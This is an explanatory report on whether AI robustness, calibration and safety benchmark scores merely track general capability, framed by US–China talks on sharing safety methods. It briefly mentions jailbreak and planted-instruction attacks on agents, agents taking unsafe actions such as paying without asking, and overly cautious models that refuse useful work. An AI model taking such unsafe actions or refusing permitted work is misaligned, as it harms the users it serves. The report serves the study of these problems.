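# Whether robustness, calibration and safety measures track general capability in machine learning

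## The question, the measures and why they matter for sharing

Machine-learning researchers test how well AI systems perform their tasks. They also test how reliable and safe the systems are, for example whether they cope with unfamiliar conditions, resist deliberate interference and report their own confidence accurately. Many of the reliability and safety scores rise as systems get better at their tasks, but some do not. This matters when a government considers helping a rival make its military AI fail less often. The government may want to help because a failure could start a crisis that neither side wants, but the same help may also make the rival's systems better at their tasks.

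The United States and China now face a version of this problem. US and Chinese security experts say in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The plans for the dialogue included an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the trade-off as both sides see it, with fierce competition over military AI and a shared fear of what it might set off. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen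 that November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which also let a driver go faster. It raises two worries that are easy to confuse. The first is that a safety method may directly improve what the rival's system can do. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer competent outputs as well as harmless ones. The second is that a more trustworthy system is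 more likely to end up in military use, even if it is no better at its task. Experiments on models can address the direct effect on performance, but not what military leaders will do with a system they trust more.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the term "capability externalities" for performance gains that accompany safety gains. They count these among the risks of cooperation, along with leaks of sensitive information and opportunities for sabotage. They also note that rivals have shared safety technology before, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more optimistic. They hold that certain safety advances give little competitive edge,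 and they compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but still exchange safety information. The comparison fits incident reports and standards better than training techniques, and neither aircraft maker has to fear being attacked with the other's products. How much a state gives away by sharing a method therefore depends on the method and what it does to the model it is applied to.

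### Models, scale and general capability

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, for example a photograph into the label "truck". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains how developers build one by training it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The program consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a large set of examples. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are first trained on billions or trillions of examples in a long stage called pre-training. A shorter stage, post-training, then adapts them to their uses. In preference-based fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, developers train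 the model further on human or AI judgements of which outputs are better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models with no published figure, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Model scale is a looser term for how large a model is in weights, data and compute, which usually grow together. Larger training runs produced most of the past decade's advances, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though developers have more recently gained a good deal by letting models work longer on each problem. Because scale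 can raise many scores at once, a safety score may rise without any safety work.

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks measure what a model can do, and others measure how it tends to behave. Known weaknesses of benchmarks include that a model may have seen the test questions during training and that good laboratory results often fail to carry over to real use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A benchmark measures performance, so a model can have a capability and still score low.

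General capability here means what a model's scores on many different benchmarks have in common, or roughly how well it performs across tasks. A model that is good at mathematics may be bad at counting objects in a picture, so any single number loses some information. To compute one, Ren and colleagues put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its raw scores are more spread out. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on this component is its capabilities score. For image classifiers they use a simpler measure, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

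### The reliability and safety properties

Suppose an army has a classifier that labels vehicles in drone photographs as tanks, trucks, buses or ambulances. It was trained on pictures taken in clear summer weather, and it is right 90 per cent of the time on new pictures of that kind.

In winter the army sends the classifier photographs of vehicles under snow. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Accuracy will probably fall, but classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary data are often more accurate under shift too. Researchers therefore also measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. If classifiers that score 90 per cent in summer typically score 70 per cent in snow, and this one scores 90 in summer and 76 in snow, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

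Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to cause failure. For example, an enemy might use trial and error to find a pattern that, when painted on a tank, makes the classifier label it a bus. Adversarial robustness is a harder standard to meet than robustness to weather such as snow, because an attacker searches for the rare input that works and can keep searching after the defender has fixed the last fault.

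The classifier also attaches a confidence to each label, and it is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 90 per cent confidence on each of a hundred photographs and is right on seventy, the gap at that level is 20 points. Calibration error is the average of these gaps over all levels of confidence. A classifier that is right on 70 per cent of photographs and gives 70 per cent confidence for every one has no calibration error, but its confidence does not help an analyst decide which labels to check. For that, the classifier also needs discrimination, which is the degree to which its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a lower score is better.

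Discrimination matters most for abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the decision to a person when unsure. The army might send every photograph with a confidence below 80 per cent to an analyst. The analyst catches the wrong labels if most of them fall below that threshold, but if they carry 95 per cent confidence, the rule adds work without catching them.

So far the example concerns what a system gets right. A safety propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A language model that advises a headquarters may be able to draft a plan for a strike, and whether it recommends a strike on thin evidence is a matter of propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of testing:

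P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely between the limits and less likely outside them. One of the tendencies they study is the readiness to answer when unsure. A system with too much of it gives the headquarters confident guesses, and one with too little refers everything back. A safety score that only counts cautious responses would therefore rank a model highest even if it were too cautious to be useful.

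Assurance concerns the evidence, from testing, analysis and documentation, that justifies confidence that a system will behave as intended. Casper and Mindermann's glossary includes under it both validation, which means checking whether the developers built the right system, and verification, which means checking whether they built it to its specification. An army that has specified a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy in summer can verify that figure and still have the wrong system for a winter campaign. Better assurance may change whether commanders use a classifier, even if the classifier itself stays the same.

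### Rank correlation

To find out whether a property rises with general capability, researchers rank many models by capability and by that property, then compare the two rankings. The table shows five invented classifiers, with rank 1 for the lowest score in each column. Before ranking, researchers reverse any safety score for which higher means less safe, so the last measure counts failed attacks.

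| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Correct labels in fog, % (rank) | Attacks that fail, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 (1) | 41 (1) | 12 (2) |
| B | −0.6 (2) | 55 (3) | 30 (5) |
| C | 0.2 (3) | 52 (2) | 20 (3) |
| D | 0.9 (4) | 70 (4) | 9 (1) |
| E | 1.6 (5) | 78 (5) | 25 (4) |

Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between a model's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares over all n models. When no two models tie, the formula is

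ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For fog, only B and C change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For attacks, the squares are 1, 9, 0, 9 and 1, which add up to 20, so ρ = 0. The capabilities correlation is the ρ between the ordering by capabilities score and the ordering by a safety score. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage and treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

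Five models are too few to conclude much. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, five give a correlation of 0.9 or higher, so chance would produce one about 4 per cent of the time. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences. If accuracy in fog ranged from 41.0 to 41.4 per cent in the same order, ρ would still be 0.9, although the strongest model would be hardly any safer than the weakest.

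### Two questions

A property is independent across models if its score shows little or no correlation with general capability when researchers compare many models. A method is capability-neutral if it improves a safety or reliability property of a given model without improving that model's task performance. The independence of a property doesn't imply that a method for improving it is capability-neutral, or vice versa.

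Suppose a defence ministry tests thirty vehicle classifiers and finds that the more capable ones are much better calibrated, so calibration is not independent of capability across these models. An engineer takes one classifier and applies a formula that lowers all its overstated confidences without changing which label is most probable. Its calibration error drops from 15 points to 3 and its accuracy stays at 81 per cent, so the method is capability-neutral. The ministry also finds that resistance to painted patterns is independent of capability across the models, with no correlation between the two. The engineer improves the classifier's resistance by retraining it on ten times as many photographs, some with painted patterns. This method is not capability-neutral, because it also raises ordinary accuracy to 88 per cent.

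Models differ in many ways at once, including their size, data and the care their developers took, and a correlation across models mixes the effects of all these differences, whereas a method changes one model in one way. Some methods lower task performance. When training a model to be safer or better behaved causes such a loss, researchers call it an alignment tax, and they call a gain from such training an alignment bonus.

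Capability-neutrality matters most directly to a state deciding whether to share a method, because the method is what the rival receives. Independence across models still matters. If a property improves with general capability, the rival can expect to gain much of it anyway as its models advance, so help adds less than it seems to. The case for help is stronger when the property does not improve with capability, because the rival's systems may then grow more powerful while remaining just as easy to fool. Even a capability-neutral method can make an army as a whole more effective. The engineer's corrected confidences leave every label unchanged, but an analyst who knows which labels to doubt will make fewer mistakes.

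### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, and they differ in what they can establish:

- Formal analysis starts from the definition of a metric and can show that accuracy enters the score by construction, whatever models one tests.
- Correlations across models show whether a property is independent in the group tested, but cannot isolate the effect of a method.
- Testbeds, which are collections of test data from changed conditions such as new weather or new cameras, show how far ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift.
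- Training experiments apply a method to one copy of a model and compare it with a copy that went without, which makes them the most direct test of capability-neutrality.
- Public attack contests invite outsiders to break a system and show whether its defences hold against people who adapt to them.
- Repeated trials of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, show whether an agent that succeeds on average also succeeds consistently.
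- Before-and-after studies of preference-based fine-tuning measure the same model on both sides of the training and show which scores move together, though such training often changes several things at once.

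## Formal analysis: metrics that contain accuracy by construction

Some reliability scores rise with accuracy because their formulas include it. Algebra alone can show this. The Brier score is the most important example because researchers often use it to measure calibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

Return to the army's vehicle classifier and sort its photographs into groups by the confidence it gave. In one group the confidence is c, and the classifier is right on a fraction a of the photographs. If a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each right label has a squared error of (1 − c)² and each wrong label has one of c². The average for the group is

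a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Both sides multiply out to a − 2ac + c². The Brier score for a whole data set is the average of these results over all groups, weighted by group size, as in the formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021). The calibration term, (c − a)², is the squared gap between confidence and how often the classifier is right. The refinement term, a(1 − a), doesn't contain the stated confidence. It is zero if the classifier is right on every photograph in the group, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the classifier is right on half of them.

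Two perfectly calibrated classifiers can have different Brier scores. Suppose one gives 60 per cent confidence for every photograph and is right 60 per cent of the time, while the other gives 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. The calibration term is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate classifier scores much better.

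Overconfidence hardly changes this. If the more accurate classifier assigned 100% confidence to every label, its calibration term would be (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its Brier score 0.10, still well below the 0.24 of the less accurate but perfectly calibrated classifier. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that the refinement term is the lowest Brier score anyone can reach by giving each group a new confidence, so the less accurate classifier can't get below 0.24 by adjusting its confidence. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) reports that the same split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule, so other scores have the same problem. A proper scoring rule is any score on which a forecaster does best by stating its true beliefs. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, traces the idea of the split back to work on forecasts in 1963.

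Classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in refinement. Suppose a third classifier is also right on 60 per cent of photographs, but gives 95 per cent confidence to half of them and 25 per cent to the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. Its refinement term is the average of 0.0475 and 0.1875, or about 0.12. This improves on the classifier that gives 60 per cent confidence every time, whose score is about twice as high, because the third classifier's confidence better separates its correct answers from its errors.

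*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. When the score concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, the uncertainty term is q(1 − q), where q is the model's overall accuracy. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a predictor that always states q gets exactly this score. The term is largest at 50 per cent accuracy and shrinks as accuracy moves towards either zero or 100 per cent. A classifier that is right 10 per cent of the time and always states 10 per cent confidence would score 0.09, the same as one that is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent. On a very hard test, this version of the Brier score can therefore favour the weaker model.

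### The pattern in real models

Ren and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of score behave differently. They compared the Brier score with root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the calibration term alone, by correlating each with accuracy on the same test, not with the capabilities score. They reversed both so that higher meant better. For language models they used MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects; PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations; and MedQA, a medical exam. The figures below are rank correlations in per cent, and the language models are chat models.

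| Test | Brier score | Brier score, tuned | Calibration error | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95.5 | 99.9 | 20.1 | −8.2 |
| PIQA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 | −7.0 |
| MedQA | 83.4 | 96.7 | 38.6 | 31.0 |
| ImageNet (vision) | 98.5 | – | 15.2 | – |

The Brier score tracks accuracy almost perfectly, while calibration error tracks it much less closely. The tuned columns support the algebraic explanation. Temperature tuning divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but not the answer it ranks highest. Good tuning removes much of the Brier score's calibration term and leaves mostly the refinement term, and on MMLU and MedQA the score then tracks accuracy even more closely.

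The explanation isn't exact for every test. Ren and colleagues' Brier score averages over all possible answers to a question, while the split covers only the confidence in the chosen answer. The two measures agree for PIQA, which offers two answers, but not for MMLU, which offers four.

The low correlations for calibration error deserve more caution. Accuracy is not algebraically built into this measure, but accurate models could still be better calibrated for other reasons. The untuned figure for PIQA, 47.9 per cent, is above the 40 per cent that Ren and colleagues treat as low. With only the 26 chat models they used, chance alone produces a correlation beyond about 39 per cent in either direction one time in twenty. The 20.1 per cent for MMLU is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

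Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. If a technique changes confidence levels without merging any, the refinement term stays the same, so any drop in the Brier score is a gain in calibration. The score can still be poor evidence about whether calibration is independent of general capability across models.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and describe them as independent of raw accuracy. They measure calibration and discrimination separately, but their summary score for predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. For example, if two agents succeed on 60 and 90 per cent of tasks and always report those rates as their confidence, both are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.76 and 0.91.

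### Failure that counts as safety

Greater capability can also lower a safety score. If a test asks only whether harm occurred, an agent that attempts something harmful and fails gets the same mark as one that refuses. Weak models then look safe, and the score tends to get worse as models become more capable.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, works this way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that its main score is the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, and that a separate record of refusals does not count toward it. Of the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B rated safest on the benchmark and had the second-lowest score on a graduate-level science test. It may have refused the tasks or failed at them, and the AgentHarm score does not distinguish between the two.

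*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) covers agents whose actions have physical effects. In its recorded episodes, no model declined a task or asked for confirmation, so refusals cannot explain why GPT-6-Astra reached an unsafe state less often at low reasoning effort (72 per cent of episodes) than at high effort (94 per cent). Some of the episodes involve instructions planted by an attacker, which an agent can ignore, so not every harmless episode is a failed attempt at harm.

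In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate safe choices from failures that happen to be harmless. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could cause harm. In one, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen shows a page demanding payment for a subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant spends no money either, but it hasn't made a safe choice. The table gives results for four of their eight models in per cent. "Harmless" covers everything except unsafe actions, while "safe when acting" is the number of safe actions divided by the total number of safe and unsafe actions.

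| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Harmless | Safe when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM 9B scores slightly higher on harmlessness than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it takes the safe action less than a third as often. Across all eight models, success on ordinary tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing safely when acting. Eight models is a small sample, but Tang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on comparing models. They removed the screenshots so that the agents could not see what they were doing. On average, useless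 responses rose from 35 to 77 per cent and unsafe actions fell from 13 to 4 per cent, so the agents scored as more harmless.

An agent that is safe only because its attempts fail will probably stop being safe once it learns to use the phone. If a test of a rival's military agents counted failed attempts as safe, any help that made those agents more competent would make them appear more dangerous, even if their choices stayed the same.

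A score can reward a model that flags everything as well as one that does nothing. R-Judge, another benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison, asks models to label 571 records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). Here π is 0.527, so the score is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

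### Perfect accuracy and the redundancy objection

An agent with perfect accuracy also has several reliability properties. It is consistent because it succeeds every time, and it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty about everything. Rabanser and colleagues add a parallel from fairness research, where a classifier that makes no errors has the same error rate for every group of people. They then consider an objection to their own project, that measuring reliability separately is redundant if sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway.

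They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

Their formula for consistency shows how quickly this difference shrinks as accuracy rises. They run each task several times, find the proportion p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds on every task 60 per cent of the time would score 0.04 over many runs. At 90 per cent accuracy the second kind of agent would score 0.64, and at 99 per cent it would score 0.96, while the first kind would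 still score 1. The objection is therefore weak at 60 per cent accuracy and much stronger at 99 per cent. It could come to apply to a fixed, narrow task such as reading one kind of radar image, even if harder general benchmarks keep appearing. A high score can also reflect consistent failure, because an agent that fails every run scores 1.

Other properties remain distinct from accuracy even when accuracy is perfect. A model that is always right can still be badly calibrated if it expresses doubt. A perfect score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee good performance under other conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that small changes in the input can sharply reduce the accuracy of a model that does well on its usual test. The objection fails altogether for safety propensities, because a perfectly capable agent that is willing to do harm will succeed at it.

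### Taking accuracy out

The simplest remedy is to drop the term that contains accuracy, as root-mean-square calibration error does by leaving out refinement. Ren and colleagues prefer this kind of measure to a rule that researchers should adjust for capability, because researchers tend to stop following such rules. They note that early work on corrupted images proposed scores that controlled for a model's capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. However, a measure without refinement no longer captures discrimination, so a classifier that gives every photograph the same confidence can still get a perfect score.

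Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under a disturbance, such as failing software tools, by its ordinary accuracy, and they cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40 to 38 per cent scores 0.95, and one whose accuracy falls from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.90. The weaker agent looks more robust, though it completes fewer than half as many tasks during the disturbance. A model that guesses at random scores about 1, since a disturbance can't make its guesses worse. Effective robustness, by contrast, compares a model with others of similar ordinary accuracy.

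Other metrics count only certain cases. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of harm by averaging over only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks scores 0, while one that commits fifty low-severity violations scores 0.75. Multiplying severity by frequency reverses the order, with an expected harm per task of 0.01 for the first agent and 0.125 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting frequency, severity and the combined figure. Some measures of hallucination, or confident false statements, likewise leave out every question the model answered correctly.

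*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) excludes cases in which a phone agent never reaches the planted attack, so that inability doesn't count as safety. Tang and colleagues' "safe when acting" figure follows the same logic, but it is calculated from a different set of moments for each model. AutoGLM 9B's 66.7 per cent is based on about 195 of the 684 moments in the main analysis, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.7 per cent on about 495. If the weaker model acts mainly when the choice is easy, the figure overstates its safety. AutoGLM 9B did nothing useful on a subset of 102 harder moments, so the figure could not be calculated for it there.

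*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests ability separately by pairing each risky task with a "capability twin", a related task that the agent can legitimately complete. If the agent completes the twin, a harmless outcome on the risky task counts as safe. This is better evidence of safety than a harmless outcome alone, though an agent that leaves a permissible task unfinished may still be too cautious or unable to do it.

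Partial correlation works on a whole group of models. It asks whether two scores still go together among models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues rank the models on both scores and on capability, use the capability ranks to predict each of the other two, and correlate what the predictions miss. For ordinary correlations r between scores x and y and capability k, the result is

r(xy, given k) = (r(xy) − r(xk) · r(yk)) / √((1 − r(xk)²)(1 − r(yk)²))

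Suppose a safety score and success at a task have a correlation of 0.5, and their correlations with capability are 0.8 and 0.6. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.5 − 0.48)/0.48, or about 0.04, so capability accounts for nearly all of the correlation between them.

In Wang and colleagues' data, none of the three safety benchmarks that most models completed was clearly correlated with success at customer-service tasks after this adjustment. The strongest partial correlation had an absolute value of 0.23. With about 20 models, however, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a useful one. AgentHarm did have a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful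 requests.

The adjustment can remove too much. If models become safer because they understand consequences better, it removes that real benefit along with the confounding. It can also remove too little, because it accounts only for the capability that researchers have measured. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, neither of which involves using tools. The adjusted figure may therefore still reflect an agent's poor tool use, which AgentHarm can count as safety.

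## Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability across language models

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Ren and colleagues correlated scores on dozens of safety benchmarks with general capability across one set of language models. Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and report the increase as progress on safety.

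Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, after "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look better for the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in a post titled *Safetywashing*, after a new company described training models to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence", though a reader of the post recalled hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Safetywashing need not be deliberate. Ren and colleagues point out that people tend to count anything a safety team publishes as safety research, and that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a funder pays for safety.

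### From benchmark scores to a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which developers had adapted for conversation, and 27 base models, which had only been pre-trained. All were open models from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Falcon, with between half a billion and 180 billion weights. GPT-4o, a closed model added for comparison, was already much more capable than all of them, and developers have since released several stronger generations, including models that reason at length before they answer.

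The calculation used twelve benchmarks to measure capability. They include MMLU and MedQA, which test academic and medical knowledge; GSM8K and MATH, which test school and competition mathematics; and several tests of logic and common sense. An invented example with two benchmarks and four models shows how the calculation works.

| Model | Maths, % (standardised) | Knowledge, % (standardised) | Capabilities score | Training compute, 10²² operations | Keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, % |
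|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 19 (−1.24) | 46 (−1.40) | −1.87 | 2 | 70 |
| Q | 33 (−0.68) | 62 (0.20) | −0.34 | 9 | 64 |
| R | 67 (0.68) | 58 (−0.20) | 0.34 | 6 | 66 |
| S | 81 (1.24) | 74 (1.40) | 1.87 | 40 | 52 |

Ren and colleagues call the table of raw percentages the benchmark matrix. The maths column has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so model P's raw score of 19 gives a standardised score of (19 − 50)/25 = −1.24.

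The squared weights in the first principal component must add up to 1. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights are always equal, so each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. P's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.24) + 0.71 × (−1.40) = −1.87.

The share of variance that this component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share is

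(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The two invented benchmarks correlate at 0.8, so the share is 1.8/2, or 90 per cent. Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 in chat models, so the formula gives 70.2 per cent. Ren and colleagues report 70.8 per cent for chat models and 78.3 per cent for base models. For twelve uncorrelated benchmarks, the share would be about 8 per cent.

The last step is to calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities score and a safety score. In the example, P is the least capable model and keeps its answer most often, S is the most capable and keeps its answer least often, and Q and R each have the same rank on both measures. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8, a capabilities correlation of −80 per cent. Ren and colleagues also calculate a compute correlation, which uses training compute in place of the capabilities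 score. The order by compute is the reverse of the order by safety, so the compute correlation is −100 per cent.

Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. The correlation with compute helps check whether a result depends on the twelve benchmarks they chose. But it is not fully separate evidence, because the base models ranked almost identically on compute and the capabilities score, with a correlation of 96.5 per cent.

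### How high is a high correlation?

Ren and colleagues give two correlations for comparison. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5 per cent. In chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The 40 per cent threshold for a low correlation is a convention, but it is about two standard deviations below that average.

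In their appendix, the twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capabilities score, to which each contributes, at between 61.5 per cent (MATH) and 89.7 per cent (MedQA). A safety benchmark that correlates at about 80 per cent therefore tracks the score about as closely as MMLU (83.2 per cent), a standard test of academic knowledge, or GSM8K (80.7 per cent), a standard test of school mathematics.

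### The results in three groups

The table gives the main results for chat models, plus two tests of image classifiers. A negative correlation means more capable models scored as less safe.

| Group | Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation, % | Compute correlation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | ImageNet-A | Labelling natural photographs that are hard for classifiers | 97.9 | – |
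| | ETHICS | Recognising everyday ethical norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| | ANLI | Reasoning about sentences, with items chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| | MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by an AI judge | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Low | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
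| | CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous part | Avoiding stereotyped guesses when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| Negative | GCG | Resisting jailbreaks built by an algorithm | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| | Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| | PGD | Resisting tiny, calculated changes to images | −41.8 | – |
| | TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8 | −22.5 |
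| | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| | WMDP, three subjects | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 | −83.0 to −91.1 |

With only 26 models, the three bias results and two of the three jailbreak results are small enough to be due to chance alone. Ren and colleagues describe the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability as low, not negative.

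#### Scores that rise with capability

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are supposed to measure alignment with human preferences, but those preferences favour competent answers, so more capable models score higher whether or not they are safer. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench without having been trained for conversation. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in two benchmarks from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The capabilities correlation was 77.7 per cent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8 per cent for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Researchers can use these hard exams in oversight experiments, but a model's score doesn't show whether anyone could supervise it.

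The correlation between truthfulness and capability depends heavily on how truthfulness is scored. The figure of 81.2 per cent comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers. In chat models, the capabilities correlation was only 32.8 per cent for truth alone, but 72.9 per cent when the score also included how informative the answers were. A weak model can avoid falsehoods as well as a strong one by answering "I have no comment", which may explain the lower correlation for truth alone. But base models showed the opposite pattern, with 74.7 per cent for truth alone and 49.6 per cent for the combined score, so this can't be the full explanation.

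ANLI and ImageNet-A were built from items that models of the time got wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks may once have measured something separate from capability, but that newer models' scores on them are barely distinguishable from overall performance. AdvGLUE adds typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark. Its correlation with capability was 65.5 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for the original questions, so the changes did not separate robustness from capability.

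#### Bias scores

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has ambiguous and disambiguated questions. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and a model shows bias if it relies on a stereotype. The disambiguated questions include the answer in the text, so the model only has to read it correctly. The capabilities correlation was −37.3 per cent for the ambiguous questions and 76.8 per cent for the disambiguated ones. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported its Gemma models' scores on them as a safety result.

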